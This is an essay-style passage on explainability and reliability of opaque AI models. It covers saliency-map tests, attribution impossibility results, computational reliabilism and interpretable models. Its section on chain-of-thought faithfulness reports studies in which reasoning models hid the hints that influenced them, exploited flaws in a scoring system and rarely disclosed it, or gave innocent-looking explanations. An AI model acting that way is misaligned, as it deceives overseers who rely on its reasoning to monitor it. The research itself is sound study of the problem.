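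But stability alone is of little use. A method that always highlighted the centre of the photograph would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Worse, a stable explanation can hide an unstable model. Suppose an invisible change to a photograph turns the one-camera version's answer from "benign" to "malignant", and the method produces the same map for the original and altered photographs. The doctor would have no sign that the answer could easily have gone the other way, whereas a less stable method might have made her suspicious.

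### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had no correct explanation of a deep network to compare saliency maps with, so they tested faithfulness with a much weaker requirement. If a map explains a trained network, it should look different after someone destroys what the network learned.

In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until nothing it had learned remained. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it does no better than guessing on new images because there is no longer any relationship between images and labels to learn. The researchers then compared the maps from each altered network with those from a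 normally trained one.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which measures how strongly the features in a network's late layers affect the answer. Guided backpropagation failed. It produces crisp pictures by computing a gradient and discarding the negative values as it works backwards through the network. Its maps didn't change however much of the network the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. A doctor who saw a lesion's border outlined in such a map could conclude, without good evidence, that the network relied on the border.

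With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the attributions, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, almost immediately became unrelated to the original signs. They trace the surviving outline to a step in which the method multiplies the gradient by the input. On a handwritten digit with a black background of zeros, that step removes the background and leaves the shape of the digit, whatever the network has learned.

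*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, points out that the results of these tests depend on the images, which may partly explain the failures. If a picture contains a single object, a good map of a trained network and a poor map of a random one may both show that object. The reply instead used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. The original failure therefore doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is useless everywhere, but it does show that a plausible-looking map is poor evidence that the map depends on the network, which was the main point of the 2018 paper.

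### What attributions can't tell a user

People often want an explanation so they can answer a what-if question. A loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether the software would change its answer if the ruler weren't there. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods can't reliably answer such questions without further assumptions about the model.

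The proof covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, as 0.5 and 0.3 added up to 0.8. Linear here means that the method treats each feature separately whenever the model adds up separate functions of its features.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and gives an applicant with no income a 0.2 chance of approval and one with an income of 50,000 a 0.7 chance. If zero income is the baseline, completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference between the two, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The chance of approval might keep rising beyond 50,000, or it might peak at 40,000 and already be falling at 50,000, perhaps because few people with higher incomes applied for this kind of loan. The attribution is 0.5 in either case, so the applicant can't tell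 from it whether earning more would help or hurt.

The theorem generalises this. Fix an input, a feature, and two ways the model might behave when that feature varies slightly, such as rising or falling. Two assumptions are necessary:

- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it.

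Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption. Now take any rule for deciding between the two behaviours from the attribution alone. Its sensitivity and specificity are the chances that it correctly recognises each behaviour, in the worst case over all models that show it. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

No rule has a better guarantee than a coin toss, which achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This is because the method mixes information about the model near the applicant with information about the model near the baseline. Whatever the model does near the applicant, someone can choose how it behaves farther away to produce any attribution.

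Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions can be unreliable outside the worst case covered by the theorem. The theorem would matter little in practice if the outputs of real models nearly always rose where their attributions were positive. But for one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight ordinary datasets, and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance.

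On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did better, and the gradient is provably reliable for small enough changes. On images, every method was close to chance, but the experiment treated single pixels as features. Few doctors need to know the effect of brightening one pixel, so a test with larger regions would have been more relevant to them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a more positive result for attributions to groups of features, though it also proves that ordinary attributions can fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features.

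Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about a model, then running it many times to find out. For example, a hospital that suspects its model relies on rulers in photographs can edit the ruler out of a few hundred of them and count how many answers change. This gives no general insight into the network, but it shows how often the ruler affects the model's answer.

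### Disagreement between methods

Since every explanation method has weaknesses, people often run several and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of the same loan denial that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted towards the denial or against it.

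The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10 percent of their top words in the same position. On photographs, SHAP and LIME agreed closely about which large regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the plain gradient ranked individual pixels in unrelated orders (a correlation of 0.001). *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found similar disagreement in tables of credit risk data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but home ownership, which LIME ranked first, came eleventh under SHAP.

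Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) observes that methods often compute different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to agree. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a patient's risk for each year of age, and she is of exactly average age. The gradient for age is 0.01, because another year would raise her risk by that amount. The Shapley value is zero, because her age doesn't make her risk differ from the average patient's. Both numbers are correct, but a doctor who saw them both labelled "importance of age" would reasonably think one was wrong.

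In practice, people seem not to work through such differences. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and researchers, in 86 percent of the responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. The data scientist with the bankruptcy example said the prediction could be trusted if the first explanation was right, but not if the second was. That reasoning is sensible, but people might choose the explanation that makes the model look reasonable, and so fail to notice when it has learned something absurd.

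Agreement between explanation methods is more encouraging. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a sign that an explanation isn't an artefact of one technique, but adds that it doesn't prove the learned relationship is correct or causal. Several methods could also share a flaw. For example, guided backpropagation produces results fairly similar to those of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

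### Criteria for a robust explanation

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, try to turn these lessons into two criteria. Explanatory robustness (ER) borrows the idea from the philosophy of science that a result deserves more confidence when several methods with different weaknesses arrive at it. But several bad methods can agree by accident, so they also require explanation method robustness (EMR), which means that each method must behave well on its own.

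Let z be an input together with the model's output, and X(z) the explanation that a method gives for it. EMR has two parts:

- If z and z′ are close, then X(z) and X(z′) must be close.
- If z and z′ are far apart, then X(z) and X(z′) must be far apart.

The tolerances for "close" and "far" depend on the context. The same conditions apply to whole models, so a method should explain similar networks similarly and different networks differently. ER likewise requires two methods with the same goal to give explanations of the same case that match once converted to a common format, and different explanations of different cases.

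The demand for different explanations is the more interesting of the two, since people often equate a robust explanation with a stable one. It rules out the method that always highlights the centre of the photograph. It also addresses the concealed instability described above, because a method fails if its explanation stays the same when a tiny change to the input flips the model's answer. Schuster and Boge read the 2018 sanity checks as showing the same kind of failure, since some methods produced nearly the same maps for a trained network and a random one, which are very different models.

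They regard the criteria as necessary for trustworthy explanations but not sufficient, because consistent explanations can still be wrong. The criteria look too strict even as necessary conditions. For the model whose score is the larger of two numbers, a small change that barely affects the output can make the gradient jump from the border to the colour. This violates the demand for similar explanations, even though the gradient is correct before and after the change. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same for every photograph, which violates the demand for different explanations even though the gradient describes the model perfectly.

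Schuster and Boge could reply that they allow exceptions where different cases credibly deserve the same explanation. But recognizing an exception requires knowing something about how the model works, which the explanation was supposed to provide. It seems better to treat a failure of EMR as a warning that something is unstable or insensitive, and then find out whether the cause is the method or the model.

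### The written reasoning of language models

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a saliency map, this text is in plain language, and the model produces it while working toward the answer. It would be a convenient explanation if it were faithful.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to alter that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model probably wasn't using the reasoning. Models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of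 the tasks.

Those models predate today's reasoning models, which get extra training to work through problems at length. In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, by adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, the resulting paper, reports that the share of such cases in which the written reasoning mentioned the hint was often below 20 percent.

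With further training to make the models use their reasoning more effectively, the rate rose but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of exam questions and 20 percent on a harder one, according to The Decoder. In another experiment, the models learned to get high marks by exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task properly, and they disclosed this in fewer than 2 percent of cases.

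Both models are now old, but studies from 2026 found similar gaps in other models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of openly available models with the final answers they gave to users. More than half of the hints' influence went unacknowledged in the answers, and 11.8 percent went unacknowledged in both the answers and the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models can act on objectionable reasoning and then give an innocent-looking explanation.

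Some researchers dispute what the hint test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for a mention can mislead. Its experiments used fairly small models, but its general point is good. Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, which isn't the same as misdescribing what happened. For example, a hint might nudge a model towards an option, and the model might then really work through the reasons for that option.

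Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A student who wants to learn the argument may lose nothing. But suppose a note in a patient's file says that a senior colleague suspects melanoma, and the model's answer follows that note. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion needs to know that the note influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related distinction between faithfulness and monitorability, which is how well someone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. A model can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if its reasoning omits key factors.

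Hints are also easy to leave out, because a model can follow one without writing anything down. When a task is too hard to do without working through it in writing, the text has to contain more of the real work. The low rates in the hint tests therefore don't show that written reasoning is uninformative in general, though they do show that an influence's absence from the text is weak evidence that it had no effect.

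Mechanistic interpretability does not rely on explanations the model generates about itself, but it needs the same kinds of checks. Sparse autoencoders are trained networks, so the features they find may depend on the random seed, as the behaviour of D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers did. Before treating a feature as a real part of a model, researchers should at least check that it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder with another seed.

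### From the model to the world

Scientists sometimes want to use an explanation of a model to learn about the phenomenon it models. For example, an explanation of a network that detects a disease accurately might also reveal something about the disease. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc methods can provide justified insights of this kind without being literally accurate, provided that scientists state the limits of the approximation and test it against evidence. Oh calls this bounded factivity. Scientists routinely use simplified models and don't reject them merely for leaving things out.

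He treats explanations as part of a cycle. An attribution suggests a hypothesis, such as that a certain gene affects a disease, and researchers test it in the laboratory. The results help them choose and refine the next explanation. He excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, but concludes from Bilodeau and colleagues that methods designed for a specific task can still work.

Oh also compares AI models with human experts. Chess players and doctors often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately, and studies have found that where experts look can differ from what they say they considered, yet we still accept their judgement. This comparison supports his case less than it seems to. An expert's track record gives us reason to trust their decisions, but the same studies give us reason to doubt their explanations. By analogy, we should trust a reliable network's answers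 but be careful with explanations of how it reached them.

Two years later, Oh was more sceptical about one step in the argument. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it don't together show how the modelled phenomenon works, even if both are perfect. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match what happens in the world, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, so neither establishes that the model works the way the phenomenon does.

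DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection in chest X-rays. The networks did well on images held back from training, and saliency maps correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, which used different markers. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The saliency maps were faithful, but they presented the markers in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs. People could tell that the markers were spurious only because they already knew something about lungs and how X-rays are made.

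Testing at other hospitals exposed that problem, but it can't expose every problem of this kind. Suppose sick patients everywhere lie in a slightly different position from healthy ones. A network that detects position would then give the same answers as one that detects disease on every X-ray anyone could collect. A sick patient who lies in the same position as healthy ones would reveal the difference. If no such patient turns up, researchers have to create the case by editing an image or finding a ward where everyone lies in the same position, and to do that they must already suspect that position matters.

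Finally, even if the model is right about every possible input and uses no spurious feature, another model could produce exactly the same outputs through a different internal computation. Both would be perfectly reliable and could have perfectly faithful explanations, but those explanations would differ, and at most one would match how the disease works. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that agreed in their predictions and found that their attributions could disagree.

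Scientists could build causal knowledge into the model, so that it can only compute its answer in the way the disease produces its symptoms. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe something real. But the explanation wouldn't have discovered that structure, because the scientists put it there themselves. Below the level of detail the scientists specified, the model can still work in its own way, so a faithful explanation of it may not describe the disease.

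All of this is compatible with the more modest version of the 2024 defence, in which explanations suggest hypotheses and experiments test them. Oh and Jin accept that role for post-hoc methods, but say that even a candidate hypothesis needs some support from outside the model, such as an existing theory or a way to test it. For example, a faithful map showing that the sealed version uses the skin just outside a lesion's border would give dermatologists a reason to examine that skin, but not yet evidence that melanoma changes it.

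## Is a good track record enough to justify relying on an opaque system?

If explanations of a network are often unfaithful or unstable, they give a doctor a poor basis for believing its answers. Computational reliabilists think she can be justified in believing the answers without explanations, as long as the system is reliable. Their view covers only what she may believe, not whether she should act on an answer or whether software could ever deserve trust in a moral sense.

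### Justification from outside the system

Computational reliabilism adapts process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she can't explain how her eyes work. Durán and Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

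Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, contrasts two kinds of justification for believing an algorithm's output. The first, transparency, is internal to the algorithm. A person is justified if someone has shown her how the algorithm reached the output and she has reason to think that account is right. The second, computational reliabilism, is external. She is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time.

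Durán, following the philosopher William Alston, uses "reliability" to mean a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, if and when those cases occur. If the sealed version had examined only five patients and been right about all of them, its record would be perfect, but it could still be unreliable in this sense.

Durán and Formanek make a similar point in their original formula. As Durán and Jongsma report it, the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. Suppose one program calculates 95 percent of chemotherapy doses correctly and another only half. Both get their first three doses right, which the worse program had a one in eight chance of doing. Their chances of getting the next dose right are still 95 percent and 50 percent. A hospital that has seen only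 three correct doses can't be sure which program it has, so it needs other evidence.

### Three families of evidence

Durán calls this evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts it into three families:

| Family | What counts | What the sealed version might offer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, low error rates, tolerance of new conditions, careful handling of data, methods with a history of success | Good results at 20 hospitals with different cameras |
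| Computer-based scientific practice | Established concepts and theories built into the system, and expert judgement in its design | Categories chosen by dermatologists, and labels from biopsies |
| Social construction of reliability | Replication, criticism and debate among people who know the field | Other groups that repeated the tests and argued about the failures |

Past failures also matter. Durán's example is Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose faulty, poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. No single indicator is enough to justify relying on a system, and how much each one matters depends on the setting.

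In this scheme, robustness is evidence for reliability. Durán and Formanek's 2018 list included robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an artefact of a simplification in it. Durán's technical family includes tolerance of new conditions and the use of data unlike the training data, and Durán and Pozzi sum up the whole family as "technical robustness". This makes sense if reliability is a propensity, because a propensity covers cases that haven't happened yet. The company would learn little about other clinics from a thousand more photographs from the test hospital, but a lot from good results with a new camera.

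Durán thinks technical performance is never enough by itself. His main example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, the chance that it rates a random photograph from the "criminal" group as more criminal than a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. They took this as a sign that the original result wasn't just overfitting.

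Durán still calls the network unreliable, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to criminology, psychology or law. So computational reliabilism, at least in its 2026 form, requires more than a good track record. This doesn't quite fit its definition of a reliable system. If the network did classify strangers correctly most of the time, its outputs would be mostly true whatever criminologists thought of it. The better objection is that nobody has a good reason to expect the network to classify strangers correctly that often.

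### One drug recommendation

BenevolentAI is a system that searches for new uses of existing drugs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Richardson and colleagues used it to identify baricitinib, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, as a possible treatment. Durán asks what justified them in believing the output was medically sound.

A defender of transparency would point to the system's knowledge graph, which maps relationships between diseases, genes and drugs. The graph showed that baricitinib acts both on proteins that help the virus enter cells and on proteins that carry inflammatory signals, while some rival drugs act only on one of the entry proteins.

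Durán's answer draws on all three families. The system used a search method with a long history of success and incorporated established biology. Physicians and chemists helped develop it. Other researchers debated the result after Richardson's team announced it. Favalli warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes, which would be especially dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. Richardson's team accepted limits on when the recommendation held, and later laboratory tests supported it.

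To show what the scientific indicators add, Durán imagines a second system that recommends the same drug from patterns in data alone, with no biology built in. He thinks researchers wouldn't be justified in believing its output until they had connected it to what doctors know about COVID-19 and run clinical trials. He admits that the reliability would then come from the people who reinterpret the output.

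Durán's example is an imperfect test of his argument because the system is not fully opaque. The knowledge graph, which he cites as one reason to call the system reliable, also partly shows why it preferred one drug to another. A system with no readable parts would be a better test, and the sealed version is close to that, since it has no dermatology built in beyond its labels. It might still do reasonably well on the scientific indicators, because doctors already know that the look of a lesion carries information about cancer, whereas nobody knows anything comparable about faces and crime.

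### Medicines and human experts

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing why they work, as Buijsman (2026) recounts in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, and researchers first explained how it acts in 1971. London concludes that where people don't understand the underlying causes, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because lower accuracy leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

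The comparison with drugs is a good answer to anyone who thinks doctors must never use what they can't explain. It also sets a higher standard than the people who make it sometimes notice. A drug trial compares what happens to patients who take the drug with what happens to similar patients who don't, rather than measuring whether the drug works as designed. The equivalent for the lesion software would be a trial that compares the health of patients whose doctors use it with that of patients whose doctors don't. A score on stored photographs is much weaker evidence. A drug also keeps the same chemical formula for decades, whereas a company may retrain its software every few months.

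In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) compares opaque AI with human experts, as Oh does. Koskinen had objected that there is no guarantee that such AI used all and only the relevant features. Peters replies that there is no such guarantee for human scientists either, yet trusting their classifications can be rational.

Opacity alone doesn't seem to rule out justified belief. But people know a lot about how other people go wrong. A hospital can expect a tired dermatologist to miss things at the end of a shift, and it can be fairly sure that she won't diagnose cancer because there is a ruler in the photo. It has far less of this knowledge about a network, so it needs more test results to reach the same confidence.

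### The regress objection

Durán and Jongsma also argue against transparency itself. Suppose the company adds saliency maps to the sealed version, and a doctor sees a red patch over a lesion's border. She needs a reason to believe that the patch shows what the network did, because the tool that drew the map is another algorithm that she can't survey, and it might have left out important variables. She could use a second tool to explain the first, but then she would need a reason to trust the second, and so on. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem of opacity from the network to the tool without solving it.

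The evidence that explanations can be fragile and unfaithful partly supports this worry. But if every warrant needs another warrant behind it, reliability indicators have the same problem. The best indicator for the sealed version is its agreement with biopsies. A pathologist reads each biopsy, and pathologists make mistakes. The evidence that they are usually right comes from their training and their patients' later outcomes, which somebody had to record correctly.

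A reliabilist can stop the regress by saying that the doctor is justified if the system is in fact reliable, even if she can't prove that it is. But a defender of transparency can likewise say that she is justified in believing the red patches if they usually show what the network used. The reliabilist's reply also doesn't help a hospital decide whether to buy the software, because the hospital needs evidence about whether the system is reliable. That evidence has to stop somewhere, whether the hospital relies on the track record or the red patches.

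In practice, though, the company can compare diagnoses with biopsies, while it usually has no correct explanation of the network to compare the red patches with. People can therefore check a model's answers more easily than explanations of those answers. The objection works best as a warning about untested tools, and it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly, because no second tool is involved.

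Durán and Jongsma propose adding transparency to the list of reliability indicators, and at one point call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Calling it necessary is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

### What a reliability figure leaves out

The most serious difficulty for computational reliabilism is deciding what counts as "an appropriate range of cases", which philosophers call the reference-class problem. A reliability figure always describes a particular population of cases, and the same system can have very different figures for different populations.

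Suppose a face network like Wu and Zhang's labels 95 percent of each group correctly. In a sample like theirs, with about 730 "criminals" among 1,850 people, about 93 percent of the people it labels criminal belong in that group. Now suppose the police use it on a crowd of 10,000 people, of whom 100 have convictions. It labels 95 of those 100 as criminals, along with 495 people who have no convictions. The same network is now right about only 16 percent of the people it labels criminal.

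A single patient raises the same problem. Suppose the sealed version has classified 10,000 photographs, 96 percent of them correctly. It was right for 87 percent of the 1,000 patients with darker skin, and for 60 percent of the 50 among them whose lesion was on a palm or sole. A new patient with dark skin and a lesion on her palm belongs to all three groups. The smallest group resembles her most, but with only 50 photographs, the true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 45 to 75 percent. If the doctor also takes into account her age, the camera and how fast the lesion has grown, the group soon contains only her, and there are no earlier cases from which to calculate accuracy.

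A sensible statistician would estimate the network's reliability in a particular case from the narrowest relevant group that still has enough data, but choosing that group requires knowing which differences between patients affect the network's reliability. If the network relies on the contrast between a lesion and the surrounding skin, skin colour matters a great deal and the patient's height doesn't. Some insight into the model would therefore help people work out how reliable it is in the case in front of them.

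Durán accepts that a system may be only locally reliable. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. Agreement with local doctors doesn't guarantee that a recommendation is right, however, and hospitals in different countries may treat the same cancer differently for good reasons. The appropriate standard for judging a system can therefore vary, as can the range of settings in which it is reliable.

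A high reliability rate also doesn't show how serious the remaining errors are. If dosing software gets 9,999 doses right and makes one ten times too large, it is 99.99 percent reliable, but that one dose may kill the patient. Humphreys raised this problem, and Durán acknowledges it, though in his 2026 chapter he leaves the answer to another paper.

Other errors don't show up in the accuracy figure. Durán discusses a network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for each patient. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and the asthma patients in the records had done well, presumably because hospitals had given them extra care. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the prediction would remove the care that had kept the risk low. Testing the network's accuracy on those records could not reveal this danger, because its predictions matched them. Someone who could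 see that asthma lowered the risk score would have had reason to ask why.

Durán can say that his social indicators deal with this case, since doctors would object to the system's assumptions, but doctors can only object to assumptions they know about. The social indicators, and sometimes the scientific ones, therefore depend on people having some idea of what the system uses. Computational reliabilism can accommodate this by counting insight as further evidence, as Durán and Jongsma suggest, but this makes it a less radical alternative to transparency than it first appears.

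Hidden errors can also be exposed without insight into the model. Krishnan, whose 2020 paper Buijsman discusses, argues that a hospital can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without explaining the model. This works when the hospital knows which groups to compare, but a hospital that never recorded skin colour couldn't find the pattern in the invented example.

### Reasons to require explanations

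Buijsman asks whether people may use an opaque system when the stakes are high. He says he makes no claim about what they are justified in believing.

Durán and Jongsma agree that whether to believe an output and how to act on it are separate questions. In one of their examples, an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the output and want to be safe, so a justified belief in the output isn't enough to decide the treatment.

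Buijsman first argues from his opponents' view that results are what count. He says an accurate system doesn't necessarily lead to accurate decisions, because in high-risk settings a person usually makes the final decision. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from a system that was 86 percent accurate. The advice didn't improve their accuracy, mostly because they stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed. He thinks good explanations would help people decide when to defer to the system, although he concedes that the usual explanation tools have made little difference in experiments.

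Explanations can also help people correct mistakes afterwards. A rejected loan applicant may accept the facts the bank used but dispute its reasoning, which she can't do without knowing what the reasoning was. Developers also want to know why a mistake happened, so they can prevent the next one. Sometimes they can guess the cause, as when a Tesla slowed down because it mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, evidently misled by colour and shape. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from outputs alone. Buijsman admits that knowing the cause may not help developers fix the problem, since they have few ways to change a network's behaviour other than retraining it.

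Some arguments for explanations would apply even if explanations made no difference to results. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. Vaassen's concern is autonomy, because people can't shape their lives around rules they can't discover. Chan thinks that respect for patients requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis, and Lazar holds that power over citizens is legitimate only if those who exercise it can account for it. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would meet part of these demands by allowing people to object to the system as a whole, but a patient still wouldn't know why the software classified her lesion as benign.

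Since nobody can yet explain large networks properly, strictly requiring explanations would ban them from all high-risk uses. Buijsman thinks that goes too far. He wants people to be able to explain the decision, even if they can't explain the software, so he would avoid systems whose output is more or less the decision itself. For instance, a clinic could use the sealed version to put the most worrying photographs at the top of a dermatologist's pile, then leave her to make and explain each diagnosis. But the order of the pile is also a decision. If the network wrongly ranked a melanoma last, that patient would wait longest, and the dermatologist couldn't explain why. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results in practice, the argument from results no longer counts against it.

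*Justifiability and AI* (2026) reaches a similar position through a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the one somebody acted on, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the act. An explanation of a model has to supply its motivating reasons, which current methods can't do, according to the article. A justification needs only normative reasons. If a lesion has an irregular border and has doubled in size since spring, those are good grounds for calling it suspicious, whatever the network responded to. The distinction is helpful, but people are good at finding reasons for a conclusion they have already seen, so a doctor who looks for grounds after reading the software's answer may find some for a wrong one.

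### Models interpretable by design

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed using models that people can understand from the start, rather than accepting a black box or explaining it afterwards. As Doboszewski and Elder (2026) summarise her reasoning in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a post-hoc explanation that merely imitates a model's outputs shows only how the model might work.

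Rudin's example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black people. According to her, the journalists had a model that reproduced the software's results and showed this bias, but they couldn't show that COMPAS reached its scores in the same way. The documentation suggests that COMPAS isn't too complicated to understand. It is a black box because it is proprietary, so an interpretable design would help defendants only if somebody published it.

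An interpretable version of the lesion software might be a scorecard. In an invented example, an irregular border scores 2 points, uneven colour 1, a width over 6 millimetres 1, and recent growth 3, and the doctor refers any patient with 4 points or more. A wide lesion with an irregular border and no other signs scores 3, so the patient isn't referred. A doctor who thinks that is reckless can say exactly which number she would change, which she couldn't do with the opaque version.

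The scorecard needs the border to be classified as regular or irregular. If the doctor does this, the software saves her little work, but if a neural network does it, that step is opaque again. Rudin's proposal is therefore more convincing for data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as a defendant's age and earlier convictions, than for photographs.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Many people assume they are, because a complex model can capture patterns that a simple one misses. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off and says that an interpretable model can usually match a black box with extra work. That work takes the time of specialists who know the subject. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear inverse relation between explainability and accuracy. Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson expected a general trade-off in their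 2018 review of neural networks for particle physics, but Dold and Fahrion found in 2022 that interpretable models could produce catalogues of star clusters about as good as existing ones. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI in medicine.

The answer probably varies by task, so a company has to build both kinds of model and compare them. If the scorecard and the network are equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the network. But his argument is hard to dismiss if the scorecard gets 90 percent of cases right and the network 96 percent, because choosing the scorecard would then mean 60 more mistakes per 1,000 patients.

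### Black boxes in black-hole imaging

Doboszewski and Elder test these ideas on a case where nobody can check the answer directly. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow, in the galaxy M87, published in 2019. The network has so few telescopes that its data fit many different images, so imaging algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that the image is fairly smooth. The data also arrive faster than the team can analyse them. The 2019 image used observations from 2017, and one published in 2025 used observations from 2021. Machine learning could shorten the delay, though the collaboration had not yet used it in its official imaging papers when Doboszewski and Elder wrote.

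Doboszewski and Elder were most worried about the opacity of simulations, which has nothing to do with machine learning. Astronomers interpret images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, by comparing them with simulations of hot gas in strong gravity. They checked the simulations against eleven facts drawn from observation, and none of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six less conventional ones seemed to, until the astronomers ran them for longer and each failed at least one test. Nobody knows whether the simulations leave out some physics or one of the measurements is wrong. Doboszewski and Elder call the simulations opaque because scientists can't tell which assumptions are responsible for their successes and failures.

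They are much more relaxed about a neural network that searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for asteroid trails. Volunteers had found 1,488 trails by eye, and the network learned from their work. It then reported 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. The network didn't have to be transparent, because people could recognize an asteroid trail and check each result. These checks show how many of the reported trails were real, but not how many trails the network missed.

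From such cases they derive four conditions for relying on an opaque method:

- Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
- Researchers test it first in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
- Its results agree with those of independent methods.

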